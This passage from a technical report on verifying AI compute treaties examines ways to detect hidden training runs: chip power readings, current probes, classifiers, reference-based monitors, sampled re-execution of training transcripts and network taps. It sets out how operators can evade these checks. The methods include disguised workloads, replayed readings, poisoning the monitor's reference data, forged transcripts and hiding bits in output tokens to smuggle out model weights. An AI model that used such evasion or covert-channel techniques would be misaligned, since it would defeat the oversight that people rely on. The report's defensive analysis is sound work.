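A verifier can put an upper bound on the computation done while readings are missing. The 10,000 chips in the running example perform about 3×10^25 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation. If 5% of their readings are missing, the verifier can assume that the chips spent every gap on hidden training. That training would use about 1.6×10^24 FLOP, or 3.9×10^24 if the chips somehow ran at full speed. Both figures are far below a limit of 2×10^25 FLOP, but even the smaller one would be enough for five fine-tuning jobs that each take 1% of the original computation.

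Treating every gap as a violation would be impractical. If each of the 10,000 chips lost contact once a year through an ordinary fault, the verifier would have about 27 gaps a day to investigate.

The verifier can't put a limit on how much false readings might hide, because it doesn't know how many there are. An operator could save the readings from a day of permitted inference and resend them while the chips are training. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) point out in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that better analysis can't solve this. The resent readings look like permitted work because they were recorded during it.

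Rahman and Tajdari assume that the operator can't do this. For that to be true of an operator that owns the hardware, they say, the chips would need three protections:

- Software on the machine can't replace the counter values before the monitoring program reads them.
- The chip signs its readings with a secret key, in a way that stops anyone from reusing old ones.
- The verifier can confirm that nobody has altered the monitoring program.

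Rahman and Tajdari leave open the problem of building chips with these protections. Their detection results apply to a hostile data centre owner only if somebody solves it.

A separate power meter could expose some forgeries in the meantime. Rahman and Tajdari plugged a desktop computer into a household smart plug and compared its readings with the chip's own. During ordinary work, each extra watt the chip reported went with about 0.97 extra watts at the wall, with a typical error of 38 W, so a chip that reported 200 W less than it used would stand out. The plug also captured the power used by the rest of the computer, which the chip's counters missed. Several disguises made those other parts work harder, raising their power use to 180–230 W, compared with 68–80 W during ordinary AI and scientific work.

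The check is weaker at a real site, where thousands of chips may share a meter and false readings from a few of them would be hard to notice. An operator could also report the true power and falsify the other eight readings.

### A probe on the power cable

The verifier could instead measure each chip's power supply directly. Gargiulo and Kulp used a Rogowski coil, a loop that clips around a cable and senses the changing magnetic field of its current. They fitted it to the cables supplying one H200, an Nvidia data-centre chip, and took 10 million readings a second. As with a building meter, the operator can't alter the readings without tampering with the probe, but it can disguise the work the chip is doing.

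The probe responds only to changes in the current, so it can't measure how much energy the chip uses, but it does show the pattern of the work in fine detail. Each training step ends with an update of the weights. Memory speed limits this update, so the chip briefly draws less current. Inference doesn't update the weights, so it doesn't produce this dip.

A much slower instrument would work almost as well. When Gargiulo and Kulp reduced their recordings to about 38,000 readings a second, accuracy fell from 97% to 95%.

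The H200 belonged to Amodo Design, a company that runs sensor-equipped chips for security research. Amodo also supplied the chip and current-sensing hardware for the Kimpson study described below. Nobody has yet repeated the probe results on another model of chip. Using such probes in a real data centre would also require access to the machines and protection against tampering. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that it would require continuous on-site monitoring too.

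### Teaching a classifier to recognise training

One way to interpret either kind of reading is to train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort recordings. Both studies use a random forest, which is made up of hundreds of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a recording, such as whether the power rises and falls regularly, and its result counts as one vote on what kind of work the recording shows. Both studies describe a two-stage forest that first separates AI from other computing and then training from inference.

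| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp |
|---|---|---|
| Readings | Nine on-chip counters, once a second | Current in the power cable, 10 million times a second |
| Hardware | Nine Nvidia models, up to 8 chips together | One H200 |
| Examples | 1,404 runs, including 421 disguised ones | 930 ordinary and 680 disguised recordings |
| Time needed for each result | 30 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Overall accuracy | 98.2% | 97% |
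| Detection of the hardest disguise, if unfamiliar | 42.6% | 48–88% |

The two accuracy figures measure different things. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier only identified whether a chip was training a model, but its tests included disguised runs of kinds that were in its training data. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier sorted chip activity into training, inference and other work. Its 97% accuracy covers only undisguised work, on language models that weren't in its training data.

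Neither figure is good enough to justify raising an alarm on every result. Rahman and Tajdari report a false-positive rate of 3.06%. If that applied to each 30-second window, one honest chip would set off about 88 false alarms a day. The verifier would have to combine many windows, as with the building meter.

Both classifiers do worse when the operator disguises training in a way they haven't learned. Rahman and Tajdari tried 20 families of disguise over five rounds, improving their classifier after each round. It detected all the disguises it had examples of. When they withheld one family at a time, average detection of the withheld family was 92.2%, and five families fell below 90%. Detection was lowest, at 42.6%, when an operator that knew how the classifier worked mixed a large amount of inference with fine-tuning that changes only a small fraction of the weights. The 98.2% that Gargiulo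 and Kulp cite as Rahman and Tajdari's average for unfamiliar disguises is actually the overall accuracy.

Disguises that spread training over several chips were much less successful. The classifier detected at least 99.6% of these disguises even when they were unfamiliar, probably because the chips still had to exchange data. This is encouraging for detecting large runs, but the tests used at most eight chips in one machine.

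With the probe, Gargiulo and Kulp tried four disguises: slowing training down, splitting up the weight updates, mixing training with inference, and mixing light fine-tuning with inference. They tested each disguise on a classifier trained on the other three. The classifier detected at least 99% of each of the first three disguises but only 48–88% of the light fine-tuning, depending on the model. Gargiulo and Kulp added a separate test for the brief dip in current during a weight update, which raised detection to at least 98%. They designed that test after seeing the disguise, so the result doesn't show how well they would detect one they hadn't thought of.

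These disguises reduced training speed by 28% to 69% on the four models with reported speed figures. If the same reductions applied, a 90-day run would take 125 to 290 days, but a one-day fine-tuning job would take at most about three days, which an operator might readily accept.

A classifier can also mistake permitted work for training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, rebuilt Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier from their published recordings and tested it on new ones. The version trained on their disguises detected all three runs in which training shared the chip with inference, but it also classified as training every recording of prefill, the part of inference in which a language model reads the prompt. The version trained without the disguises misclassified only 2.4% of prefill but completely missed one of the three runs. Part of the problem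 may lie in the reconstruction, which used a lower sampling rate and fewer measurements and reached only 91% accuracy on the original recordings.

### Comparing the chip with its declaration

The other approach needs no examples of training. The verifier records the operator's declared work and later flags anything that looks different. This is harder to evade in principle, because hidden work has to look like the declared work, not just unlike training. Scher and Thiergart had described the idea, but Kimpson found no earlier study that tested it with sensors outside the chip.

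Kimpson's preprint used 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200. The declared work was decode, prefill and idling, all with one small language model of 168 million parameters. The monitor works as follows:

1. Cut the recording into five-second windows, starting a new one every second, and calculate 25 measurements that describe the pattern of the current in each.
2. Score how unusual each window is, using an isolation forest fitted to recordings of declared work. The forest splits those recordings at random on one measurement after another. An unusual window ends up alone after a few splits and gets a high score. A typical window takes many splits and scores low.
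3. Score a second set of declared recordings, made on another day, and set the threshold so that 5% of them exceed it.
4. Raise an alarm when three out of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold, and end it after five in a row that don't.

The reference therefore consists of the recordings used to fit the forest and those used to set the threshold. The monitor works well if both sets are sound. In a day of recordings that Kimpson hadn't used for either purpose, there were 188 episodes of hidden training during declared inference, each lasting 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The monitor was in alarm during every episode or within five seconds of it. Among episodes that set off a new alarm, the median delay was 3.0 seconds. In 47 cases the alarm was already on when the episode started, perhaps because of the previous episode.

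Those episodes all used the same kind of disguise, which alternated training with inference. On other recordings, the monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the windows for every kind of disguise tested. That result is less independent, because Kimpson obtained it while still developing the method.

The false-alarm result sounds better than it is. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. It was generating text for only 0.475 hours, or about 28 minutes, during which there were no false alarms. When nothing happens during a test, a simple rule gives the highest rate that the result can't rule out, with 95% confidence:

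highest rate ≈ 3 ÷ hours tested

For 0.475 hours, this gives 6.3 false alarms an hour, or about 150 a day on a single busy chip. The true rate may be far lower, but Kimpson would need three days of recordings without a false alarm to show that it was below one a day. Even one a day per chip would be far too many for a site with 10,000 chips.

A classifier that Kimpson fitted to the same chip also detected all 188 episodes, with three false alarms in the 28 minutes of text generation. Those 28 minutes are too short to show that the reference method is better. Its clearer advantage is that it needs no examples of training, but it can't identify the undeclared work. When the chip ran undeclared programs unrelated to AI, the reference method's alarm was on 99.8% of the time, while the classifier raised no alarm. An alarm from the reference method is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't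 prove that anyone trained a model.

### How a missing workload can blind the monitor

Suppose the operator declares decode, prefill and idling, but the inspectors record only decode. The reference is then incomplete, even though nobody has cheated. Kimpson tested this case and found that the result depended on which part of the reference was incomplete.

| Used to fit the forest | Used to set the threshold | Threshold | 188 hidden episodes | 8.35 hours of declared idling |
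|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, prefill, idling | Decode, idling | 0.629 | All detected | One alarm |
| Decode | Decode | 0.569 | Alarm already on at the start of 164 | In alarm 99.97% of the time |
| Decode | Decode, idling | 0.786 | All missed | No alarms |

When idling was missing from both parts, the monitor treated it as undeclared work. Kimpson calls this a loud failure, because the verifier can tell from constant alarms on permitted work that something is wrong. The verifier has to look at how long the alarms last, though, because only four began during the idle recordings, and that count alone wouldn't have raised concern.

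The monitor failed silently when idling was missing only from the recordings used to fit the forest. The data used to set the threshold contained 340 windows, half decode and half idling, and the rule allows 5% of them, or 17, to exceed the threshold. Because the forest was fitted only to decode, and an idle chip looks very different from one generating text, the 170 idle windows got high scores. The threshold had to rise until only about 17 of them were above it.

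Hidden training also looks different from decode, but less than idling does. Every window in which training shared the chip with inference was above a threshold of 0.569, but none was above 0.786. With the threshold at 0.786, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms on decode or idling, so its record looked cleaner than the working version's.

The higher threshold also hid the other mistake in the reference, which was that prefill was missing from both parts. This should have caused constant alarms. The monitor flagged every prefill window at the lower threshold but none at the higher one, so an inspector can't assume that a workload missing from the reference will always trigger an alarm.

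### When the operator corrupts the reference

An operator could deliberately cause the same failure by running some training while the verifier records the reference. Kimpson tested this by adding windows of undisguised training to each part.

Adding 18 windows of training (90 seconds) to the 340 windows used to set the threshold (about half an hour) was enough to hide the disguised run that most resembled permitted work. The rule sets the threshold so that 5% of the windows exceed it, so once training makes up about 5% of the data, the threshold lies among the scores for training. The change also made false alarms on declared work rarer, so again there was no warning.

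Including training in the recordings used to fit the forest has a different effect, because the forest learns to treat training as normal. When 7% of the windows in those recordings came from full fine-tuning, the monitor no longer flagged any of a separate full fine-tuning run. It still flagged every window of the lighter kind of fine-tuning. The disguised run that most resembled permitted work went entirely undetected only when training made up about 60% of the windows used for fitting.

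Changing the threshold wouldn't remove the problem. Kimpson tried thresholds from 1% to 10%, and adding between 4 and 38 windows was enough to hide the same run.

### Protecting and testing the reference

The most important safeguard is for the verifier to witness the recording and make sure the chip runs only the declared work. This is difficult because the recording has to take place on the operator's own chips. Kimpson's reference was trustworthy because the researcher ran everything. Nuclear inspectors comparing warheads with a template would face a similar problem, since they would first have to establish that the template came from a real warhead.

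Baker and colleagues suggest recording the reference on the verifier's own chips instead. The operator couldn't then corrupt it, but recordings from one chip would have to match the behaviour of another, and Kimpson didn't test whether they do. Alternatively, the verifier could check the recordings with an existing classifier before accepting them. The stricter version of the classifier that Kimpson rebuilt would be a poor choice, because it would reject every recording of prefill.

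The verifier should also record the reference over several sessions. Kimpson fitted a small reference to about four minutes of decode from each of three days. On average, each one flagged 29% of the decode from other days, compared with 11% of the rest of its own run. The full reference, which covered several days, flagged only 5 of 850 decode windows. But three of the five decode runs were part of that reference, and all five took place within a few days. It is unknown whether a reference would still work after months of wear, changing temperatures and software updates.

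Both parts of the reference need to include each type of declared work, and the verifier should set aside some recordings of each type for testing. If the monitor flags those recordings, the reference is missing something. But the monitor that failed silently would have passed this test, so the verifier also needs control tests to check that the monitor flags recordings known to be of training.

A control test on undisguised training would have exposed the failure caused by the idle recordings, because the failed monitor flagged only 0.17% of windows, while the working one flagged all of them. The same test would not have exposed the 90 seconds of training in the threshold data. With that data, the monitor still flagged over 99.6% of undisguised training but missed the disguised run completely.

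The two results differ because undisguised training is easy to tell apart from declared work, so the threshold can rise a good deal before the monitor starts to miss it. A useful control therefore has to resemble permitted work as closely as the hidden training would. This means the verifier needs some examples of disguised training, even though the monitor isn't trained on them. It probably needs several kinds, since a forest that had stopped flagging full fine-tuning still flagged the lighter kind.

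The verifier can run control tests often and with little effort by feeding stored recordings into the monitor without telling the operator. Frequency matters because a silent failure can go unnoticed until the next test, so a monitor tested monthly could miss training for a month. But a stored recording tests only the analysis. The verifier would have to run something on the chip itself to find out whether the probe is still working and attached to the right cable.

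### From one chip to a data centre

Permitted and hidden work had similar scores even on one chip. With the complete reference, declared work scored between 0.39 and 0.68, and training between 0.66 and 0.71. The overlap came only from the first window of each decode run, but a busier chip could easily produce more overlap. Kimpson's declared work came from a single small model. A cloud company may serve many models to thousands of customers, whose requests vary in length and arrive at unpredictable times. Every kind of declared work has to be included in the reference, and a more varied reference may make it easier for training to pass as normal, though nobody has measured how quickly this happens.

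Kimpson's instrument took about 200,000 two-byte readings a second, so 10,000 probes would also produce about 4 GB of data a second, or 345 TB a day. The verifier would have to analyse the readings near the chips and keep only the results, and the device doing the analysis would need protection too. Putting one probe on several chips would reduce the cost, but Kimpson didn't test that either.

A more basic weakness of fitting probes to only some of the chips is that the operator can put hidden training on the others, since it can see the probes and decides which chips do which work. If the operator assigned work without knowing where the probes were, and 10% of the chips were doing hidden training, 30 randomly placed probes would cover at least one of those chips 96% of the time. The verifier would need to move the probes without warning or cover the remaining chips with the on-chip counters,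 whose readings it trusts least.

The largest gap in the evidence is how well detection works against an operator that adapts. Kimpson's disguises were fixed in advance and didn't respond to the monitor's scores. They also didn't include light fine-tuning mixed with inference, which was the hardest disguise for both classifiers to detect. When Rahman and Tajdari let an evader study their classifier, the evader devised new disguises, and the classifier detected as few as 6% of these before they retrained it. The reference method may hold up better, since the evader would have to imitate declared work closely, but nobody has yet tested it against an evader that adapts.

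## How much of the record must be checked afterwards?

A training record must be locked during training so that the operator can't change it later, but the verifier can then inspect a small random part of it at any time, even months afterwards. The size of that part depends mainly on how small a violation the verifier wants to catch. A check made after a run has finished can't stop it, so this approach suits rules that rely on deterrence or on proving compliance.

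### Fixing a record without revealing it

The usual tool is a cryptographic commitment. The operator puts its data through a hash function, a public formula that turns any amount of data into a short string, and gives the string to the verifier. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 32 bytes whether the input is a single word or a terabyte of weights. Changing one digit of the input produces a different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second input that produces the same string. When the operator later hands over the data, the verifier hashes them again and compares the new string with the original. A match shows that the data haven't changed since the operator committed to them.

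A commitment doesn't show that a log is accurate, because an operator can commit to a false log as easily as to an accurate one. The verifier therefore needs either commitments from a device that the operator can't control or a way to test the log's contents.

A commitment hides the data unless they are short enough to guess. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) considers a verifier that tries every plausible sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments that language models produce. With one chip as fast as those that mine Bitcoin, the verifier could work out any text of fewer than about seven tokens within a month. Committing to longer passages prevents this.

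### From a chip's memory to a training transcript

Shavit's 2023 scheme takes its commitments from the chips themselves. It works like this:

1. Governments keep a directory of who owns each AI chip.
2. At random moments, the chip's built-in software pauses it and copies the piece of the model's weights in its memory. The operator stores the copy. The chip keeps the hash, or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts.
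2. The operator reports the hashes from its chips, along with hashes of the matching transcripts, which must list the data in the order the chips used them.
3. The verifier picks chips at random. An inspector visits them, or the operator ships them to a neutral site. The inspector checks each serial number, reads the stored hashes and looks for signs of tampering.
4. The operator loads the transcripts for those chips into a computing cluster that both sides trust. The cluster checks that training as described would produce the weights that the chip recorded, and that the run obeyed the rules. It reports only whether the operator passed.

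The snapshots have to be taken at random times because an operator that knew the schedule could load innocent weights just beforehand. The physical inspection matters because an owner with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its security features but usually leaves visible damage in doing so.

Small runs need transcripts too, because the verifier can't tell the size of a run from a fragment of its weights. An operator might also report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended. Shavit would prevent this by making every run start from random weights that the verifier can reproduce. Fine-tuning starts from a finished model, so it would need an exception, and the verifier would have to add the earlier run's computation to the total.

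A harder problem is that the same chips also run programs such as climate models, which have no weights to record. Shavit found no reliable way to distinguish these programs from training and concluded that some chips would have to be exempt for now. If an operator with 100,000 chips exempted 10% of them, the exempt chips would be enough for the whole 10,000-chip run in the running example. Scher and Thiergart rate weight logging on chips as moderately feasible and expect it to take one to five years, though they think it is worth trying on existing chips.

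### How many chips to inspect

Suppose a share q of the operator's chips took part in a forbidden run, and the verifier inspects n chips at random. The chance that it misses all the offending ones is (1 − q)^n. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, it needs:

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − q)

If 1% of the chips were used in a violation, an inspector must check 299 chips at random to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If 10% were, 29 checks are enough. For a given percentage, the total number of chips makes almost no difference, provided it is much larger than the sample. But an operator that buys more chips can run the same job on a smaller share of them, and the inspector then needs a larger sample.

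An offending chip is also useless as evidence if it holds no snapshot of the run. If snapshots are taken at random times, at an average rate of f per day, a chip that has worked on the run for t days holds at least one with probability 1 − e^(−ft). Rare logging reduces this probability by lowering f, and a short retention period reduces it by limiting t to the days that the record covers.

| Average time between snapshots | Record kept for | Chance that an offending chip holds one | Sample if 1% offend | Sample if 10% offend |
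|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every chip always holds one | – | 100% | 299 | 29 |
| 10 days | 30 days | 95% | 314 | 31 |
| 10 days | 7 days | 50% | 594 | 58 |
| 100 days | 30 days | 26% | 1,155 | 115 |
| 100 days | 7 days | 7% | 4,430 | 442 |

Frequent snapshots slow training, since the other chips may have to wait while one pauses. At one snapshot per chip every ten days, a run on 10,000 chips would pause about 1,000 times a day. If each pause held up the whole run for a second, the run would lose 1.2% of its time. Taking snapshots a tenth as often would cut the loss to 0.12%, but the verifier would have to inspect nearly four times as many chips.

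Shavit's equation combines these factors:

chips to inspect per period ≥ [ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − q × w)] × (Tm ÷ T)

Here p is the detection probability the verifier wants, Tm is the length of an inspection period in days, T is the length of the run, and w = 1 − e^(−f × Tm) is the chance that an offending chip holds a snapshot. The share of offending chips is q = H ÷ (a × T × C), where H is the size of the run in FLOP, a is the FLOP one chip can perform in a day, and C is the number of chips the operator owns. This is the smallest share that could finish the run in time, with every offending chip working at full speed.

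If the operator owns 100,000 chips and uses 10,000 of them for a 90-day run, q is 10%. With monthly inspections and a snapshot every ten days, a 95% chance of detection takes about 30 inspections, or ten a month. Shavit calculated how many chips a verifier would have to inspect each year for a 90% chance:

| Size of run (FLOP) | Operator owns 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
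| 3×10^23 (GPT-3) | 243 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 10^25 | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3×10^26 | – | 60 | 6,020 |

These figures assume chips as fast as an H100 and runs spread over a year. A shorter run uses more chips at once, so the verifier needs fewer inspections during the run, but the number of inspections per year stays about the same. The operator also gains little by using fewer chips for longer. Shavit found that this lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%, because the verifier has more opportunities to inspect each chip.

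The column for 10 million chips matters because several companies could each lend a few chips to a shared run. A verifier could catch this only by treating all the world's chips as a single stock. Shavit estimated that, with chips three times as fast as an H100, catching a run of 10^25 FLOP anywhere would take 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take about 232 inspectors, compared with 280 at the IAEA in 2021. But the count of 20.2 million AI chips given earlier is twice the 10 million Shavit assumed. If all of them were three times as fast as an H100, the job would take about 470 inspectors.

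For rules that limit the size of a run, Shavit guarantees the stated probability only for runs at least twice the limit, because a snapshot from before the run crosses the limit shows nothing illegal. To catch smaller violations, the verifier has to set its target below the legal limit and inspect more chips.

### Re-running part of the training

Once the verifier has a transcript, it has to check whether the training happened as recorded. Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original, so the trusted cluster starts from a few randomly chosen checkpoints, trains on the recorded data and checks whether it reaches the next checkpoint. This method, called re-execution, also helps to lower β, the amount of hidden work that a power meter can't rule out.

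The same sampling arithmetic applies. If the operator falsified 10% of the segments between checkpoints, re-running 29 segments chosen at random gives a 95% chance of including at least one false one. The compute needed depends on the length of the segments. The table gives figures for the running example, a 90-day run on 10,000 chips, assuming each checkpoint takes up 10 TB.

| Length of segment | Storage for all checkpoints | Re-running 29 segments | Re-running 299 segments |
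|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 21.6 PB | 290,000 chip-hours (1.3% of the run) | 3 million chip-hours (14%) |
| 6 minutes | 216 PB | 29,000 chip-hours (0.13%) | 299,000 chip-hours (1.4%) |

With hour-long segments, a trusted cluster of 1,000 chips would need 12 days to re-run 29 of them, and four months to re-run 299. Shorter segments would cut those times to about one day and 12 days, respectively. The operator would need ten times as much storage, but this isn't very expensive. At the €500 per 28 TB disk that Cankaya and colleagues assume, 216 PB would cost about €3.9 million.

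Two honest runs don't give exactly the same weights. Computers round the result of each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and thousands of chips working in parallel don't always add in the same order. The differences are tiny at first but grow with each update. So the verifier has to accept a segment that ends close to the recorded checkpoint, and must decide how large a difference to allow.

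Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this tolerance in their preprint *SciCheck*. They score each segment by the distance between the re-run's final weights and the recorded checkpoint, divided by the distance the weights moved during the re-run. A perfect match scores 0, and a segment that the trainer never computed but filled in by repeating an old checkpoint scores 1. The verifier re-runs segments of its own training and sets the tolerance at ten times the largest honest error. For a small image classifier, this gave tolerances from 0.05 to 0.84, depending on the run.

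A tolerance near the top of that range makes it hard to distinguish honest rounding differences from invented updates. In one test, a trainer computed the first 35 updates of a 50-update segment and made up the other 15. The segment scored 0.58, below the verifier's tolerance of 0.65, so the verifier accepted it. The check also wrongly rejected 3% of honest runs of that classifier.

Otherwise the results roughly matched the formula. If 10% of a run is made up and ten segments are re-run, the run should escape detection 35% of the time. The actual rate was between 31% and 49%, depending on the type of model. The classifier had the highest rate, mostly because of bad luck in the draws.

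Re-execution seems hard to replace with a check that needs less computation. Nguyen and colleagues also tried to detect the invented runs from statistics that the trainer reported about each update. Given an invented run and an honest one, their best detector rated the invented run as more suspicious at most 56% of the time, barely better than chance.

The largest model in these tests had about 500,000 parameters (weights), so the results are weak evidence of how large rounding errors would be in frontier training. The verifier also trained a complete model of its own, partly to set the tolerance, so the whole procedure took 1.5 to 2.3 times the resources of retraining. A government could not do that for a frontier run, so it would have to set the tolerance by re-running segments it already knew to be honest.

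Sampling can also miss a small violation that matters. In the running example with hour-long segments, a sample of 29 out of 2,160 segments would have a 1.3% chance of including any particular hour. An operator that spent one hour training on forbidden data, or planting a hidden behaviour in the model, would almost certainly not be caught.

The draws must also stay secret until the operator has committed to the entire run. If the verifier announces ten draws one at a time as training proceeds, the operator knows after the tenth that nobody will check the rest. Nguyen and colleagues suggest giving every segment the same independent chance of a check, so that the operator learns nothing about later draws from past ones.

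### Forging a transcript

Re-execution comes from proof-of-learning, which Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021 as a way to prove ownership of a model. Only the real trainer should have a sequence of checkpoints that lead from one to the next, so a thief who copied the finished weights would fail the test. From 2022, other researchers published attacks showing that a cheat could construct a record that passed the check with less computation than honest training requires. No proof-of-learning method had been proven secure when Shavit wrote.

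Monitoring is a harder case than theft because the operator did train the model and can build a false transcript out of the true one. A government might also be willing to spend twice the cost of the run to hide it, whereas a thief gains nothing from an attack that costs more than honest training.

Shavit suggests making the operator commit to its settings and training data before the run starts. The operator then can't construct a false transcript that ends at the recorded weights, because it has to commit before it knows what those weights will be. This is hard to do for reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its own training data during the run. The verifier can also keep some of its tests secret, as the IAEA does, so that the operator has to commit to a transcript without knowing exactly how it will be checked.

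*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a test that takes less compute than retraining every segment. A model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than text from earlier or later in its training. For each segment, the verifier measures how well the checkpoint predicts a sample of the data that the operator says came just before it, and compares this with data from the rest of the run. If the checkpoint doesn't predict the claimed data noticeably better, the verifier marks the segment for retraining. The verifier also marks a random selection of other segments, in case the operator added undeclared data to every segment.

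That random selection matters because the memory test can show that the declared data were used but can't rule out other data. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), a preprint, found that a statistical test of this kind couldn't reliably detect added data. It describes a method that re-executes updates during the training run instead of afterwards. A program running alongside the training records a fingerprint of the weights before and after every update, together with a hash of the data, and links each entry to the previous one. It also replays about 1% of the updates immediately to check that they follow the declared method.

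The method worked on language models with up to 2 billion parameters, 4,000 times the size of the largest in *SciCheck*. Training took at most 19% longer in the main tests. If each update has an independent 1% chance of being replayed, the chance that at least one forbidden update is replayed is about 10% when there are ten of them and about 95% when there are 299. Liu and Sharma report that the method detects added, removed or substituted text with near certainty in amounts that earlier research found were enough to corrupt a model.

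Liu and Sharma's scheme, however, is meant to guard against a researcher who exaggerates results, and its security depends on a scrambled program on the trainer's own machine. They assume that the trainer can't alter or imitate this program. That may be reasonable for a public leaderboard, but a treaty verifier would have to assume the same of a state that owns the machine.

### Fingerprinting everything that crosses the boundary

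A network tap avoids the need to trust the chips. Cankaya and colleagues propose putting a device on every cable between an AI cluster and the outside world, to fingerprint all the traffic in both directions. They designed it mainly for clusters that serve models to customers:

1. The device overwrites parts of each packet's address label that the sender could use for hidden messages. It then releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries no message either.
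2. It hashes the contents of the packets, in groups, and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The operator keeps the contents.
3. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The operator sends the matching contents to a secure verification centre, along with the inputs that produced them.
4. The centre re-runs the work and checks that it gives the same hash.

If the operator misreported 0.1% of its traffic, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding an example.

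The design's main attraction is that no processor has to be trusted by both sides. Optical splitters give each side a copy of what the other's equipment sends:

| Part | What it does | How the two sides check it |
|---|---|---|
| Packet filter | Overwrites labels with random numbers | Both see its output and know which numbers it should have used |
| Random-number devices | Supply the numbers for the filter | Each side provides one, and neither can choose the combined result |
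| Hash processor | Fingerprints the contents | The operator recalculates the hashes and sees that nothing else goes to the verifier |
| Timer on the verifier's link | Stops hashes from carrying messages in their timing | The operator controls it; the verifier's equipment checks that the hashes are unchanged |

For a cluster of 100,000 chips serving customers at full capacity, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the operator would have to store up to 1,260 PB of contents a year and the verifier up to 200 PB of hashes. Disks for the contents would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. The storage estimates are deliberately high because they assume that every token has its own packet and hash. Hashing 150 packets together would cut the verifier's storage to about 1.3 PB, but each check would then mean re-running more work.

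Nobody has built the device. A software simulation handled 39 megabits a second, and the cluster in the estimate would send about 8,000 times as much. Other engineers have built packet filters that work at 100 gigabits a second, and Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could produce a demonstration in a few months. They leave the verification centre to others, along with the physical monitoring required to make sure the building has no other way to communicate.

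The device can't detect training as it happens, because chips exchange gradients inside the cluster. It is designed to stop the results of hidden work from getting out. The biggest remaining leak is through the answers the cluster sends to customers. Even after those answers are checked, an operator could hide about 0.1 bits in each token through choices that look like rounding differences. With 200,000 chips at full capacity, the operator could smuggle out 40 megabits a second that way, enough for a 1 TB model in under three days.

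Taps on the links between chips would give a more direct view of training. The LessWrong post *a system overview for near term low trust AI compute* discusses sampling these links so that the operator can't predict which one the verifier will read, or when. A commenter on the post recommends starting with inference, since the methods for verifying training aren't ready.

### When the record has gaps

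Commitments let the verifier detect gaps in the record. If the verifier holds a hash and the operator can't produce the matching data, the verifier knows that something is missing and when it dates from, but still has to decide what to assume about the missing data.

Suppose an honest operator has lost 2% of its segments to disk failures. If a verifier draws 29 segments and treats any missing one as a violation, it has a 44% chance of wrongly condemning the operator. Ignoring missing segments would be worse, because a dishonest operator could delete the segments it had made up. A sensible compromise is to make the operator report losses before the draw. The verifier then counts the reported losses as possible hidden training, up to an agreed limit, and treats any segment that goes missing after the draw as a failed check.

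The limit on missing time, like the limit on missing chip readings, depends on what someone could do undetected during it. In the running example, a limit of 1% would leave enough time for one fine-tuning job of the size assumed earlier.

Ordinary breakdowns could use up that allowance. Cankaya and colleagues cite Meta's figures for training its Llama 3 model, which work out at one unexpected interruption per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, the 10,000-chip run would have about 430 interruptions in 90 days, or five a day. If each one stops the run and destroys the work done since the last checkpoint, a run with hourly checkpoints would lose half an hour each time on average. That adds up to 10% of the run, during which the chips were busy but left no checkpoint to test. With six-minute checkpoints, the figure falls to 1%. The verifier can also compare Meta's failure rate with the operator's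 reports. An operator that claimed 20 breakdowns a day would have to explain why its chips failed four times as often as Meta's.

Shavit would also have the verifier investigate if an operator reported that many of its chips had been lost or destroyed beyond recognition, since those chips might have held the evidence.

How long to keep the record depends partly on cost. *SciCheck* lets the trainer delete each batch of checkpoints once the verifier has drawn its sample, which cuts storage by a factor of 5 to 17. But if a whistleblower comes forward a year later, the hashes of the deleted checkpoints will be of little use, because there will be nothing to compare them with. The disks needed to keep all the hourly checkpoints from the running example would cost about €390,000, which is small compared with the cost of the run. The operator may worry more about theft, since the archive would contain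 every intermediate version of its model and all the data that went into it.

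## How can a deployed model be monitored from partial evidence?

A training run keeps thousands of chips working together for weeks, while a deployed model does millions of small, unconnected jobs at any site that holds a copy of the weights. A copy running on eight chips would be too small to see in satellite images or to be included in MIRI's proposed register of clusters.

The records are also more sensitive, because they contain customers' secrets, such as medical questions, legal drafts and company code, as well as the developer's. A model used only inside the developer's own company has no release date, price list or customers who might complain.

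Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule that lets developers deploy a powerful model widely only after tests show that its risks are manageable. To enforce it, a verifier needs to know that the model answering requests is the one that passed the tests. If the rule also limits what people may do with the model, the verifier needs evidence about the conversations as well.

### Re-running a sample of requests

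The obvious check is to give a trusted copy of the model the same request and compare the answers, but these will often differ even if the operator is honest. The cause is the same rounding differences that affect re-run training, which here depend partly on how many other requests the chips are handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model gave 80 different answers to one prompt sent 1,000 times, with all deliberate randomness switched off.

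The method compares single tokens instead of whole answers. At each step, a model gives every possible next token a score. The server adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, so a verifier who knows the seed can recreate them exactly. Any remaining disagreement must come from rounding or from something the operator changed.

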